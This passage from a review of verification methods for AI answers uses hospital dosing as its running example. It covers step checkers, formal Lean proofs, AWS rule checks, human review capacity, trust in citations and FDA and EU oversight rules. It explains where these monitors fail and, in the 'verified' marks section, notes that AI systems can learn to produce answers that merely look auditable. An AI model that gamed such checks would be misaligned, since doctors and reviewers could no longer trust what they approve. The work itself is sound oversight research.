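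A certificate can show that approved rules lead to a recommendation. The cancer software by Al-Dajani and colleagues could produce such a certificate. For the scan that the physician removed, the certificate would correctly show that the rules recommend the scan, but not that this patient should have it.

Claims of completeness are easy to certify when the collection is closed and small enough to search. A program can list every record in version 12 of the hospital's knowledge base and confirm that none mentions drugs D and F together, but it can't list everything that is true of the two drugs. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem when models looked for resource leaks, in which a program fails to release a resource such as an open file. Showing that a function is free of leaks requires following every path the program can take, including paths through code the models hadn't received.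 The models flagged 75% of the functions that had leaks, but also 73% of those that didn't.

Whether a claim can be certified depends as much on its wording as on what kind of claim it is. A developer can make an answer certifiable by replacing "the drugs are safe together" with the weaker claim "the knowledge base has no record of an interaction." This is honest, but it leaves the doctor to decide what the absence of a record means for the patient's treatment.

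The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because there are other ways to trust an answer. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that patients do better with them. A hospital could likewise compare a system's recommendations with what happened to thousands of patients and, if the record is good, rely on the system without examining its steps. This is a serious objection for recommendations, where the outcome can be observed and new patients resemble earlier ones. It works less well for rare combinations of drugs, or after the hospital changes its records.

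Judging a system only by its results doesn't work at all for explanations, because the reader also receives the steps and may act on them. A programmer repairs the line that the explanation names, and a doctor may remember a false claim about the kidneys and apply it to another patient. A hospital could follow its patients for years and establish that the system's doses are safe without learning whether the reasons given for them are true.

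## Checking the steps by machine

A hospital that gets thousands of answers a day from a system can't check by hand whether each step of the reasoning is true. Software can compare each step with the retrieved text, but that takes judgment. Software can also check a formal proof, which takes no judgment once somebody has translated the question and the records into logic.

### Comparing each step with the evidence

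Before building a checker, Jeon, Yoo and Lee measured how often a search agent's steps go wrong (*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, 2026). They ran Search-R1, which Khan and Bhuyan also tested, on three public sets of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Reviewers labelled 500 runs per set, guided by a language model's suggestions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 38.8% of the agent's answers were correct, but more than half of those came from runs with a faulty step. On HotpotQA, about a fifth of the correct answers came from such runs. In about half or more of the faulty runs, the agent drew a claim from an irrelevant document or from no document.

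Their checker, GraphRail, turns the question, the documents and the agent's reasoning into triples. Small language models do this extraction, and ordinary software does the comparing. A question about the maximum daily dose of drug D becomes a requirement with a gap:

(drug D, maximum daily dose, ?)

The software looks for a matching triple in the documents and another in the reasoning. It scores each match by its weakest part, so a perfect match on "drug D" can't make up for the wrong relation. It then compares the values that fill the gap and assigns one of six states:

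| State | Do the documents fill the gap? | Does the reasoning address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | Yes, with a different value |
| Unsupported | No | Yes, with a definite value |
| Grounded | Yes | Yes, with the same value |
| Unused | Yes | No |
| Open | No | Yes, but without a definite value |
| Missing | No | No |

When GraphRail audits a finished run, it compares each step only with documents that the agent had already retrieved, so a guess doesn't count as supported if the agent finds the evidence later. It flags the run if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if a requirement is still missing at the end.

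The table compares GraphRail, using its medium-sized extractor, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the same Search-R1 runs. A run counts as faulty unless the reviewers labeled it error-free.

| Question set | Runs that were faulty | Faulty runs caught by GraphRail | GraphRail's flags that were correct | Faulty runs caught by GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini's flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
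| HotpotQA | 54.8% | 96.0% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 82.6% | 90.8% | 87.4% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| MuSiQue | 93.8% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 61.2% | 98.0% |

GraphRail catches far more, but mainly because it flags nearly everything. On HotpotQA, these figures imply that it flagged about 84% of the sound runs, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. Jeon and colleagues rank the checkers by a score called F₆, which gives much more weight to recall R (the share of faulty runs caught) than to precision P (the share of flags that are correct):

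F₆ = 37PR / (36P + R)

GraphRail gets the highest F₆ of the checkers tested, with 94.3% on HotpotQA. But a program that flagged every run without reading it would get 97.8%, and would also beat GraphRail on the other two sets. A reviewer using GraphRail's flags would still have to read almost every run.

The six states are more useful as feedback to the agent, because they tell it whether to search again for a missing fact or correct an unsupported claim. This feedback raised Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%, but another agent, ReAct, did worse with it on two of the three sets.

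GraphRail would probably miss the danger to the patient who takes drug E. It derives its requirements from the question, so a question about a dose does not require it to look for interactions. It might also flag a correct answer of 20 mg as unsupported, because no document contains that value.

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) use one language model to check another model's steps as it answers. The answering model writes one triple at a time, and the verifier compares each triple with the passages and the earlier steps. It looks first for loops and breaks in the chain, then for things the passages don't mention, and then for wrong relations between things they do mention. If it finds a fault, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the answering model tries again. To train the verifier, the researchers had a larger model insert errors into valid chains of steps.

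They tested SAFE on 3,000 questions from the same three sets, each with ten passages that included the necessary evidence. They first removed questions for which they couldn't find a complete chain of triples, between 3% and 14% of each set. With five small and medium-sized models, average accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, it fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The stronger GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about three points on 300 questions, which could be chance.

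It is less clear that the gain comes from checking. Suggested corrections helped much more than explanations of the fault. Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% with corrections alone and 77.9% with explanations alone. All five models finished between 84% and 86%, however well they had done without help. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that verification works with any model, but the same result would occur if the verifier, which was trained on questions from the same three sets, were in effect supplying the next step. The scores cover only final answers, so they don't measure how often the verifier accepted a bad step.

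In another test, the researchers removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to detect the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. Removing the passage left a visible break in the chain of facts. A missing record 3 leaves no such break, because records 1 and 2 already lead to an answer.

### Rewarding supported steps in training

Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that training a model to give correct answers improves its citations. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, therefore reward the steps as well. Their method starts by measuring how often the untrained model is right (x₀) and how often it is wrong (y₀). The rewards are then

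- +y₀ for a right answer, or for declining when the passages don't contain the answer
- 0 for declining a question that the passages do answer
- −x₀ for a wrong answer.

A model that answers with a probability p of being right earns p·y₀ − (1 − p)·x₀ on average. If declining earns nothing, answering pays only when

p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 59.2% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. Given those figures, it should answer only when it is at least 78% likely to be right. A less accurate model would have a lower threshold, which keeps it from learning to decline every question.

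The second part of the method divides the credit among the steps. A checker marks each step as supported if it uses only the evidence the dataset's creators listed for that question. When an answer scores above the average of several attempts, only its supported steps get credit, and when it scores below, only its unsupported steps get blame.

During training on MuSiQue, FaithRL raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%, while two methods that rewarded only the outcome produced no meaningful rise. On average across two models and three sets of questions, FaithRL's rate of wrong answers was 4.7 percentage points lower than that of those two methods, and its rate of correct answers was 1.6 points higher.

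Most of the reduction in wrong answers seems to come from the reward for the answer rather than the credit for steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training left 14.4% of answers wrong. Adding only the new answer reward cut this to 8.8%, adding only the step credit cut it to 12.0%, and adding both cut it to 7.3%. The step credit also helped restore accuracy, which the answer reward alone had lowered.

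The rise in supported steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training rewarded the same quantity the researchers then measured. There is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on. The share of sound steps in correct answers there was 68.3%, compared with 52.3% after ordinary training.

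FaithRL needs thousands of questions for which somebody has already listed the evidence, and few hospitals have that many. It also doesn't check individual answers for the reviewer, so if about one step in six is still unsupported, the doctor has no way to tell which steps those are.

### What a proof checker does

GraphRail, SAFE and FaithRL all depend on a model's reading of a sentence. Formal proof removes this dependence from the inferences, although not from the translation. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A formal version of the dosing problem for patient A might look like this:

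- Premise 1: max(D) = 40
- Premise 2: for every patient p, if rate(p) < 30, then limit(p) = max(D) / 2
- Premise 3: rate(A) = 25
- Goal: limit(A) = 20

The proof applies premise 2 to patient A, shows that 25 is less than 30, replaces max(D) with 40, and calculates a result of 20. If a model leaves out the comparison or tries to prove a result of 30, the kernel rejects the proof.

In Lean, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, which causes problems for medical rules that have exceptions. Suppose patient A takes drug E, and somebody adds a fourth premise from record 3, which sets the limit at 0 for anyone who takes drug E. Lean still accepts the proof of 20 mg, but it also accepts a proof of 0 mg. The premises now contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also accept a proof of 400 mg. The translator should have added "and p does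 not take drug E" to the conditions of premise 2, so a correct proof depends on the translator knowing about record 3.

Suppose a model writes a Lean proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A mathematician can check the proof by running Lean and ignore how the model found it, because the proof is a certificate of the kind described earlier.

The mathematician still has to read the statement, including the definitions it relies on. If the definition of a prime number accidentally included every odd number, the kernel would accept a proof of a much easier theorem under the same name. A careful reader also checks which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets an author assume a statement without proving it.

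### Proofs that start from a table

A mathematical proof starts from axioms, but a proof about a dose or a population has to start from somebody's data. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, connects Lean to data tables in a system called EG-VAR. It has four layers:

1. **Tools.** Ordinary software looks up cells and counts, adds or ranks them. Each result is attested, meaning that the software records the query, the table and the result. No other part of the system can create such a record.
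2. **Interpretation.** Prepared rules, called lifts, define what a result means. For a table of craters, the tools can report that the row with the largest diameter has "cleopatra" in its "name" column. A lift turns this into the claim that Cleopatra is the crater with the largest diameter.
3. **The Lean kernel.** It accepts or rejects the proof.
4. **A language model.** It chooses the tools, proposes an answer and writes the proof. The guarantees hold even if it is unreliable.

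One rule, called mkVerified, can mark a claim as verified:

attested result r, and claim w is among the claims that r establishes → w is verified

The language model can't create an attested result, so it can't get a claim labeled "verified" from memory. Ren calls an attested result the only route to that label, but the audit software also accepts a second route, which still needs a tool result. The result enters the proof as an axiom, and a lift converts it into a claim. The system has three weaker labels (supported, plausible and speculative). A claim's label can be lowered but never raised, so a guess can't become verified later.

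The proof can include calculations, which Proof-Carrying Numbers can't yet check. One question is how many more people the Spanish Inquisition's tribunal in Córdoba executed than the one in Valencia, counting executions in person and in effigy. The tools return 17 and 19 for Córdoba and 2 and 0 for Valencia. The formal goal requires an answer equal to (17 + 19) − (2 + 0), and Lean confirms that 34 is correct. With a suitable lift for record 2, the system could verify 20 mg in the same way.

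If the model can't produce an acceptable proof, the system abstains. Ren proves that every verified answer depends on a real tool result and that every accepted inference is valid. Both theorems assume that the lifts and the software around Lean are correct. The core Lean library has only about 1,000 lines, so an auditor could read it, but the Python file that runs the process and writes the tool results into the proof has more than 4,400.

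An auditor can run Lean on a saved proof without using the language model again. But "attested" here doesn't mean digitally signed, so to confirm that the table contained the numbers, the auditor has to repeat the queries on the same version of the table. The table therefore still has to be frozen.

### How much the proofs add

The main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly when it only read the table, and 114 when it could use the tools prepared for that table. With EG-VAR, it answered all 120 correctly.

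The score of 120 out of 120 depended on formal goals prepared in advance. Another Claude Sonnet model drafted each goal, GPT-5.4 criticised it, and Lean checked that it was well formed. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults but didn't edit individual goals. The model that took the test therefore received a goal that already specified the column, filter and calculation, whereas the model with tools alone had to work these out from the question.

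This advantage matters for the six questions that accounted for the difference. In one, the model with tools alone counted four parties with more than 10% of the vote instead of three. Another asked "which time" had the lowest magnitude, and the same model answered 08:36, which is arguably as good as the date the prepared goal asked for. The comparison shows the benefit of settling what a question means at least as much as the benefit of proof. The questions were also fairly simple, since 88% needed only one tool result.

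A second test used tables with false values, to see whether the model would follow the table or its memory. In one table, Egypt had a population of 12 and Yemen about 25 million. Asked which was larger, Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered Egypt, in all three runs. Adding "According to the table below" to the question didn't change this. The results below show how many of 20 answers agreed with the altered table:

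| Setup | Sonnet 4.6, large changes | Sonnet 4.6, small changes | Haiku 4.5, large changes | Haiku 4.5, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| With tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Haiku, the weaker model, followed the tools every time, so only Sonnet needed the proofs. Ren had predicted that the model with tools would override the table in at least three of five subject areas, but when the changes were large, Sonnet did so only for country populations.

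Following the table isn't always the better response. A population of 12 is plainly a mistake that a careful analyst would report, but EG-VAR marks "Yemen has the larger population" as verified because the claim follows from the table.

### When a model writes the formal statement

Few questions in practice come with a prepared goal. Ren therefore repeated the main test with a model translating each question into Lean, a task called formalisation. Of the 120 questions, Sonnet's statements led to

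- 101 answers that agreed with the reference
- 4 wrong answers caused by formalisation errors (3.3%)
- 5 answers based on a different but defensible reading
- 2 disagreements caused by faults in the benchmark
- 8 cases with no answer.

One error was on the question "How many hurricanes occurred in the month of September?" The column contained entries such as "September 1979", but the formal statement matched only cells equal to "September", so the system answered 9 instead of 19. For a question about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the model's notes described the search as restricted to that country, but its formal statement didn't include the restriction. The kernel accepted both proofs because each answer was correct for its formal statement.

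The automatic version gave 112 answers, and 11 (about 10%) differed from the reference. The same model with the same tools and no proofs differed on 6 of 120. Some of the 11 are defensible, so these results don't show that adding proofs makes answers worse, but they also give no sign that the automatic version makes fewer mistakes. Its advantage is that each misreading appears in a short formal statement, where somebody who reads Lean can find it.

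The lower error rate of 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain. Ren ran Opus only on nine questions where Sonnet had made a formalisation error or failed to finish, and kept Sonnet's results for the other 111. The figure is therefore right only if Opus would have made no new errors on those 111.

### A commercial version

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells a related service that checks answers against rules the customer defines, according to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer turns a document, such as a leave policy or a dosing guideline, into logical rules about named variables. When a chatbot answers, the service translates the question and answer into the same variables and tests them against the rules.

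Suppose a hospital's rule is that patients with a filtration rate below 30 may take at most 20 mg of drug D. If the conversation gives a rate of 25, the claim "this patient may take 40 mg" is invalid. If it doesn't give the rate, the claim is satisfiable, meaning it could be true or false depending on the missing fact. The AWS service also has an "impossible" verdict for contradictions, as *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* explains, so that conflicting premises can't be used to prove that the patient may take 400 mg.

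The translation is again the weak point. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in the translation's accuracy. A variable described only as "dose" could mean a single dose or a daily total. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the customer sets a confidence threshold, and the service reports a translation that falls below it as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict. This does not catch wrong translations that score above the threshold, such as the one about September.

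AWS advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%", which is the company's own best-case figure. A buyer would also need to know how many answers the service left undecided and how accurate it is on the buyer's own rules. A claim that the service finds valid is true only if the rules and the stated facts are true, although AWS's documentation describes such a claim as "definitively true" (*GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*).

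In December 2026, AWS launched Greenlight, which applies the same kind of reasoning to what AI agents do and blocks actions that break a company's rules, as Pogorelec reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Someone still has to translate the rules into a form a machine can check, but actions should be easier to check than prose. A request to a hospital's ordering software, for example, already has separate fields for the drug and the dose.

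### What remains trusted

Ordinary software can catch some bad translations. A program could have compared the model's notes on the Congo question with its formal statement and found the missing restriction. Ren also built a version in which three models translate a question independently, but didn't test it. Agreement among them would be reassuring only if they didn't share the same misunderstanding. People can translate a few important rules themselves, as Farrugia and Dingli did for their drug claims.

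The interpretation of the source can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital's table has a column called "max", and a lift treats its values as daily maximums when they are limits for a single dose. Proofs that use the lift will all be valid, but their answers will all contain the same error. An expert has to check each lift only once, but a single table of country populations needed 63 of them. In the EG-VAR experiments, models wrote and criticised the lifts too.

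Choosing what to check is harder to automate. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model split each mathematics problem into parts and a program checked the results, in some cases against a condition that the model had supplied. The program was reliable and passed all 42 of its own tests. But on 20 problems the whole system got only 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, because the program had checked the wrong parts. The model on its own got all 20 right each time.

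One problem had two solutions, a = 0 and a = 2, but the model proposed only 2. The program substituted 2 into the condition, found that it held, and passed the answer. It couldn't detect the missing 0 because it tested only the proposed answer. Yin found the error by having software solve the equation and compare the complete set of solutions with the model's answer. The tests were small and used one model, but the mistake doesn't depend on the model, because checking more proposed answers never shows that the list is complete.

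Yin finds the same weakness in an earlier system that checks each step of a mathematical solution in Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements and decides which cases they cover. If the model leaves out a case, every remaining step can still pass.

Better proofs also don't help when people choose the wrong rule. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that an AI agent design always preserves its stated rules. For example, two agents that share a budget of $100,000 can't spend $45,000 and $60,000 at the same time, even if neither knows about the other's plan. But Sterling notes that the system will enforce a badly specified rule just as strictly. If somebody types an extra zero into the budget, the agents may spend a million dollars, and the proof that they obeyed the limit will still be valid.

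Taking the test from a source other than the model therefore helps. In a small experiment with fictional patients, Yin checked a model's diagnoses of appendicitis against the Alvarado score, an established clinical rule with eight inputs. One patient's laboratory results were missing, so the software calculated that the score could be anywhere from 3 to 8 and did not support the model's confident diagnosis.

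A hospital could do something similar for drug D. Its pharmacists could require every dosing proof to also state that no record in the current version forbids taking the drug with anything on the patient's list of medicines. Software can check this by searching all the records, because the collection is closed. The proof of 20 mg for the patient who takes drug E would then fail even if the model overlooked record 3, but a pharmacist would have had to think of the requirement first.

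## Whether reviewers can and do check

A pharmacist can write safety requirements into a dosing proof, but most answers come without a proof. For those, the last safeguard is a person reading the screen. An answer is checkable in principle if a competent person with unlimited time could work out from the records whether it is right. It is checkable in the time available if that person could finish before somebody has to act on it. It counts as checked only if somebody has worked out whether it is right.

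A pharmacist could in principle check the answer of 20 mg for the patient who takes drug E by reading the whole knowledge base and finding record 3. A doctor with three minutes per patient has time to open records 1 and 2 but not to read the rest, and may open neither if the two citations look tidy.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gives A answers a day with n claims each, a reviewer needs t minutes per claim, and the hospital can spare M minutes of review a day. The share of claims that reviewers can check is

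s = M / (A × n × t)

Checking every claim in 1,000 answers a day would take 100 hours, assuming three claims per answer and two minutes per claim. One pharmacist who spends six hours a day checking can cover 180 of the 3,000 claims, or 6%.

If 2% of the claims are wrong, there are 60 errors a day. A pharmacist who checks claims at random and notices 80% of the errors in them will find about three, and the other 57 will reach the doctors.

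Random sampling works much better against errors that repeat. If the pharmacist notices a share d of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one of k errors is about

1 − (1 − s × d)^k

Suppose all 60 errors have one cause, such as the model misreading record 2 in the same way each time. If each occurrence gives the pharmacist an independent chance to notice it, the chance of catching the problem on the first day is about 95%. For an error that affects a single patient, the chance is about 5%. A month of sampling would also give the hospital a good estimate of how often the system makes errors that a pharmacist can recognise, but it would do little to protect a patient with an unusual combination of drugs.

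The hospital can improve on random sampling by checking the riskiest claims first and starting with the quickest checks. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports that its method raised a test score from 52.3 to 58.1. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer who reruns the experiment uses 40 minutes of computing time, gets 58.1 again and misses the problem. Comparing the two settings files would reveal it in three seconds.

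They also point out that checking is only one of three kinds of work. Somebody also has to put the answer into a checkable form first and establish that the check is reliable. The two minutes per claim in the hospital's calculation don't include either of these. They also don't include the search for missing records, because a reviewer who checks only the claims in the answer never looks for record 3.

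### What readers do with citations

The largest relevant experiment suggests that readers trust an answer more when it cites sources, without checking those sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions about public affairs. Some participants saw the answers without links to references. Others saw them with links, some valid and some broken or leading to invented sources. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

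References raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. This effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. References had a statistically significant effect on only three of the nine questions, which did not include those about vaccine schedules and universal healthcare, so the result may not carry over to medicine.

The answers were the same whether or not the links worked, so the experiment shows that bad links gain undeserved trust. Because Li and Aral didn't compare true answers with false ones, it doesn't show that bad links lead people to accept more false answers.

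*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that recorded how often people looked at the citations. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants were given relevant web pages as citations, and others were given pages from somebody else's question. Citations raised the trust ratings, but five citations raised them no more than one did.

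Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation, which displayed a web address. The study did not record whether participants read the page, so 9.8% is a generous estimate. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked any.

Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones. When participants checked an irrelevant citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies may disagree because readers can see immediately that a web address is about the wrong subject, but have to click an invented address about the right subject to find out that it's fake. But so few participants looked at the addresses that this probably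 explains only part of the disagreement.

The researchers found the "relevant" pages in this experiment by searching the web after the chatbot had written its answer. The pages were on the right topic, but nobody established that they supported the answer. Participants who trusted an answer more because of these pages may also have been too trusting.

Neither experiment involved professionals. Ding and colleagues paid their participants two dollars for about 17 minutes, and nobody was harmed if a rating was wrong. A pharmacist who is legally responsible for a dose has a much stronger reason to open the record, but may have little time to do so with 200 more doses to approve that morning.

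### Whether better displays help reviewers

Since most people won't hunt for evidence, developers can try to make it easier to reach. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether SymGen's links from numbers to their data fields help. Each person read four summaries of basketball games, two with the links and two without, and compared them with a table of statistics. In some of the summaries, the researchers had replaced one correct number with a slightly different one from another field. They paid a bonus for correct judgments.

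The links cut the average time per summary by about 20% but made no difference to how often people found the errors. People were nevertheless 5% more confident in their judgments when they had the links.

The time saved is useful. If the hospital's pharmacist got the same benefit, they could check 7.5% of the claims instead of 6%, and would find between three and four errors a day instead of about three. But confidence rose without a matching improvement in accuracy, and a reviewer who feels surer may check less. With only 240 judgments, the study could also have missed a modest improvement or decline in accuracy.

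AI assistance can also move work from writing to checking. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices and compares each draft with the source material. The test user was a sworn expert in Germany whose reports courts and insurers rely on. He wrote three reports with the system and three without it.

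With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long, research in documents took a third less time, and the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. The final review can therefore have taken no more than about 13% of the original total, so doubling it added much less time than the expert saved on writing.

The doubled review time could mean that the expert was careful, or that the drafts needed a lot of correction. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure how many errors remained in the finished reports or assess automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. In separate tests, the system caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 72% of invented statements, so the expert still had to find the rest. The study involved one person and six reports, which is enough to show that the problem is worth studying but not to measure how large it is.

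In finance, *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) proposes giving reviewers a trace of how the system found its evidence. The trace lists where the search started, which links it followed in a knowledge graph, which it rejected, and which page each piece of evidence came from. For one question, about Amazon's 2019 net income, the trace showed that the second and third pieces of evidence came from 2017. It also showed that this happened because the system required evidence about the right company but only preferred evidence from the right year. A developer could use this to fix the system.

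A trace like this may not help an accountant. The search in the Amazon example accepted 16 links and rejected 441, and few reviewers will read through them all for a single figure. Lunyakin acknowledges that no measurement shows whether the traces shorten checking, make reviewers more confident or catch errors they would otherwise miss. A study with financial analysts is planned. The system's citations scored only 0.515 out of 1 for agreement with the reference evidence, which Lunyakin interprets as roughly half being right, so reviewers would have to inspect the citations even with a trace.

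### When reviewers have to judge reasoning

Reviewers seem to do worst when the question is vague. For *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), ten people rated 30 pieces of AI reasoning for faithfulness to the evidence on a five-point scale, and three people did the same for another 200. Their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of at most 0.018. In the first group, one rater found an unsupported claim in every item, while another found one in only 5%.

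The three raters in the second group agreed more when they only had to say whether an item contained an unsupported claim. Pairwise kappa then ranged from about 0.15 to 0.58. In the guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators reached 0.85 on the even more specific question of whether a quotation supported a claim. Both were co-authors who knew the definitions well, so training may explain part of the difference. A hospital should probably ask its reviewers "Does this record state this dose for this patient?" rather than whether the reasoning looks sound.

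Shin also had six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check 15 of the rated items for unfaithful reasoning. The human raters had identified none of the 15 as unfaithful. The models identified six on average, and the best identified nine.

This result is very weak evidence against human review. Shin chose the 15 items because a theorem in the same paper predicts that their reasoning is unfaithful, so the "right" answers come from the theory, not an independent check. All 15 were supposed to be unfaithful, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 15, and the test can't measure how often the models would wrongly flag sound reasoning. Even if the labels are right, a score of zero out of 15 is compatible with people detecting up to about 18% of such cases.

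### What the rules ask for

Under US law, a reviewer's ability to check software's output helps determine whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version of this guidance dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

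The software has to meet four criteria. The fourth, as the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes it, is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on it. Software that fails this criterion may count as a medical device and have to meet the rules for devices.

FDA recommends that, to satisfy the criterion, developers state the intended users and patients, list the medical information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, according to a summary in the National Law Review. This could help the patient who takes drug E. Unlike two accurate citations, a screen showing "other medicines: not considered" would let the doctor know what to look up.

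FDA also considers whether there is time to check. The National Law Review reports that the agency will weigh how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates. The limitation on urgent decisions used to be part of the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time-critical". A developer therefore can't be sure whether a dosing tool for a busy emergency department qualifies for the exemption.

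The US criterion covers whether a doctor could check the answer and, less precisely, whether the doctor would have time to check it. It depends on what the software is for, and a tool could satisfy it even if no doctor ever opened a record.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. People can be aware of this bias and still not resist it. The article generally requires a check only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

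These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, a date that the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hospital whose dosing system falls into the second group has more than a year and a half to find out whether its doctors really check the system's answers.

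### Do marks such as "verified" help?

Supporters of visible provenance argue that people can rely on a system to the right degree only if they can see what its answers are based on. Lunyakin applies this argument to finance, drawing on earlier research about trust in automation. Critics reply that a "verified" mark or a neat row of citations leads people to trust an answer more than the checking behind it justifies. Qian and Ge compare the situation to a used-car market, where buyers can't inspect quality and so go by signs of it that are easy to produce. An AI system can learn to produce answers that look auditable without being any more accurate.

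The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because higher trust isn't the same as better-calibrated trust. Calibration improves when people accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones, without doing worse on the other. Suppose citations raise the share of right answers that doctors accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. Doctors then trust the system more, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accept 25% more wrong answers.

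Some findings support showing provenance. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave irrelevant citations less credit. SymGen's links saved time without a measurable loss of accuracy. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw AI answers with references clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answers without them, so links do prompt some people to look.

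Other findings support the critics. People trusted invalid links as much as valid ones and looked at fewer than a tenth of the sources cited in answers. SymGen's links raised confidence without improving accuracy. Participants who trusted the AI answers more spent less time evaluating them, but this correlation might have another cause.

None of these studies tested a tick like the one Proof-Carrying Numbers puts beside a figure that matches its record. The closest evidence is from Li and Aral, who highlighted uncertain passages in orange and, for some participants, confident ones in green. Trust fell in both versions, but less when green was included. They did not test green alone, so the effect of a purely reassuring mark is unknown.

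A small calculation shows why the effect could go either way. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong. A tick appears on 95% of the right answers and on 60% of the wrong ones, because the figure is often copied correctly and the mistake is elsewhere. Then:

| | Share of all answers | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a tick | 93.25% | 3.2% |
| Without a tick | 6.75% | 29.6% |

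The tick lowers the risk of error only from 5% to 3.2%, so "verified" overstates what it means. A missing tick is far more informative. Reviewers with limited time could read only the answers without a tick, about 7% of the output, and find 40% of the errors.

But suppose doctors used to catch half of the errors by reading everything with moderate care. If they start skipping ticked answers, they can catch at most 40% of the errors, even if they check the rest perfectly. The tick therefore helps a pharmacist who had time to sample only 6% of the claims but harms a doctor who used to read every answer.

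The critics seem right about casual readers, who mostly don't look at sources. The question is open for professionals, but a hospital could settle it for its own staff fairly cheaply. Qian and Ge recommend comparing reviews with and without the extra information, using a mixture of planted errors, naturally occurring errors and correct answers. The hospital could give its pharmacists 200 test answers that will never reach a patient, 40 of them wrong, and show the ticks on a random half. It would then compare how many wrong doses they approved, how many right ones they rejected, and how long they took, with and without the ticks. Some of the wrong answers should have a tick and two accurate citations but leave out record 3.
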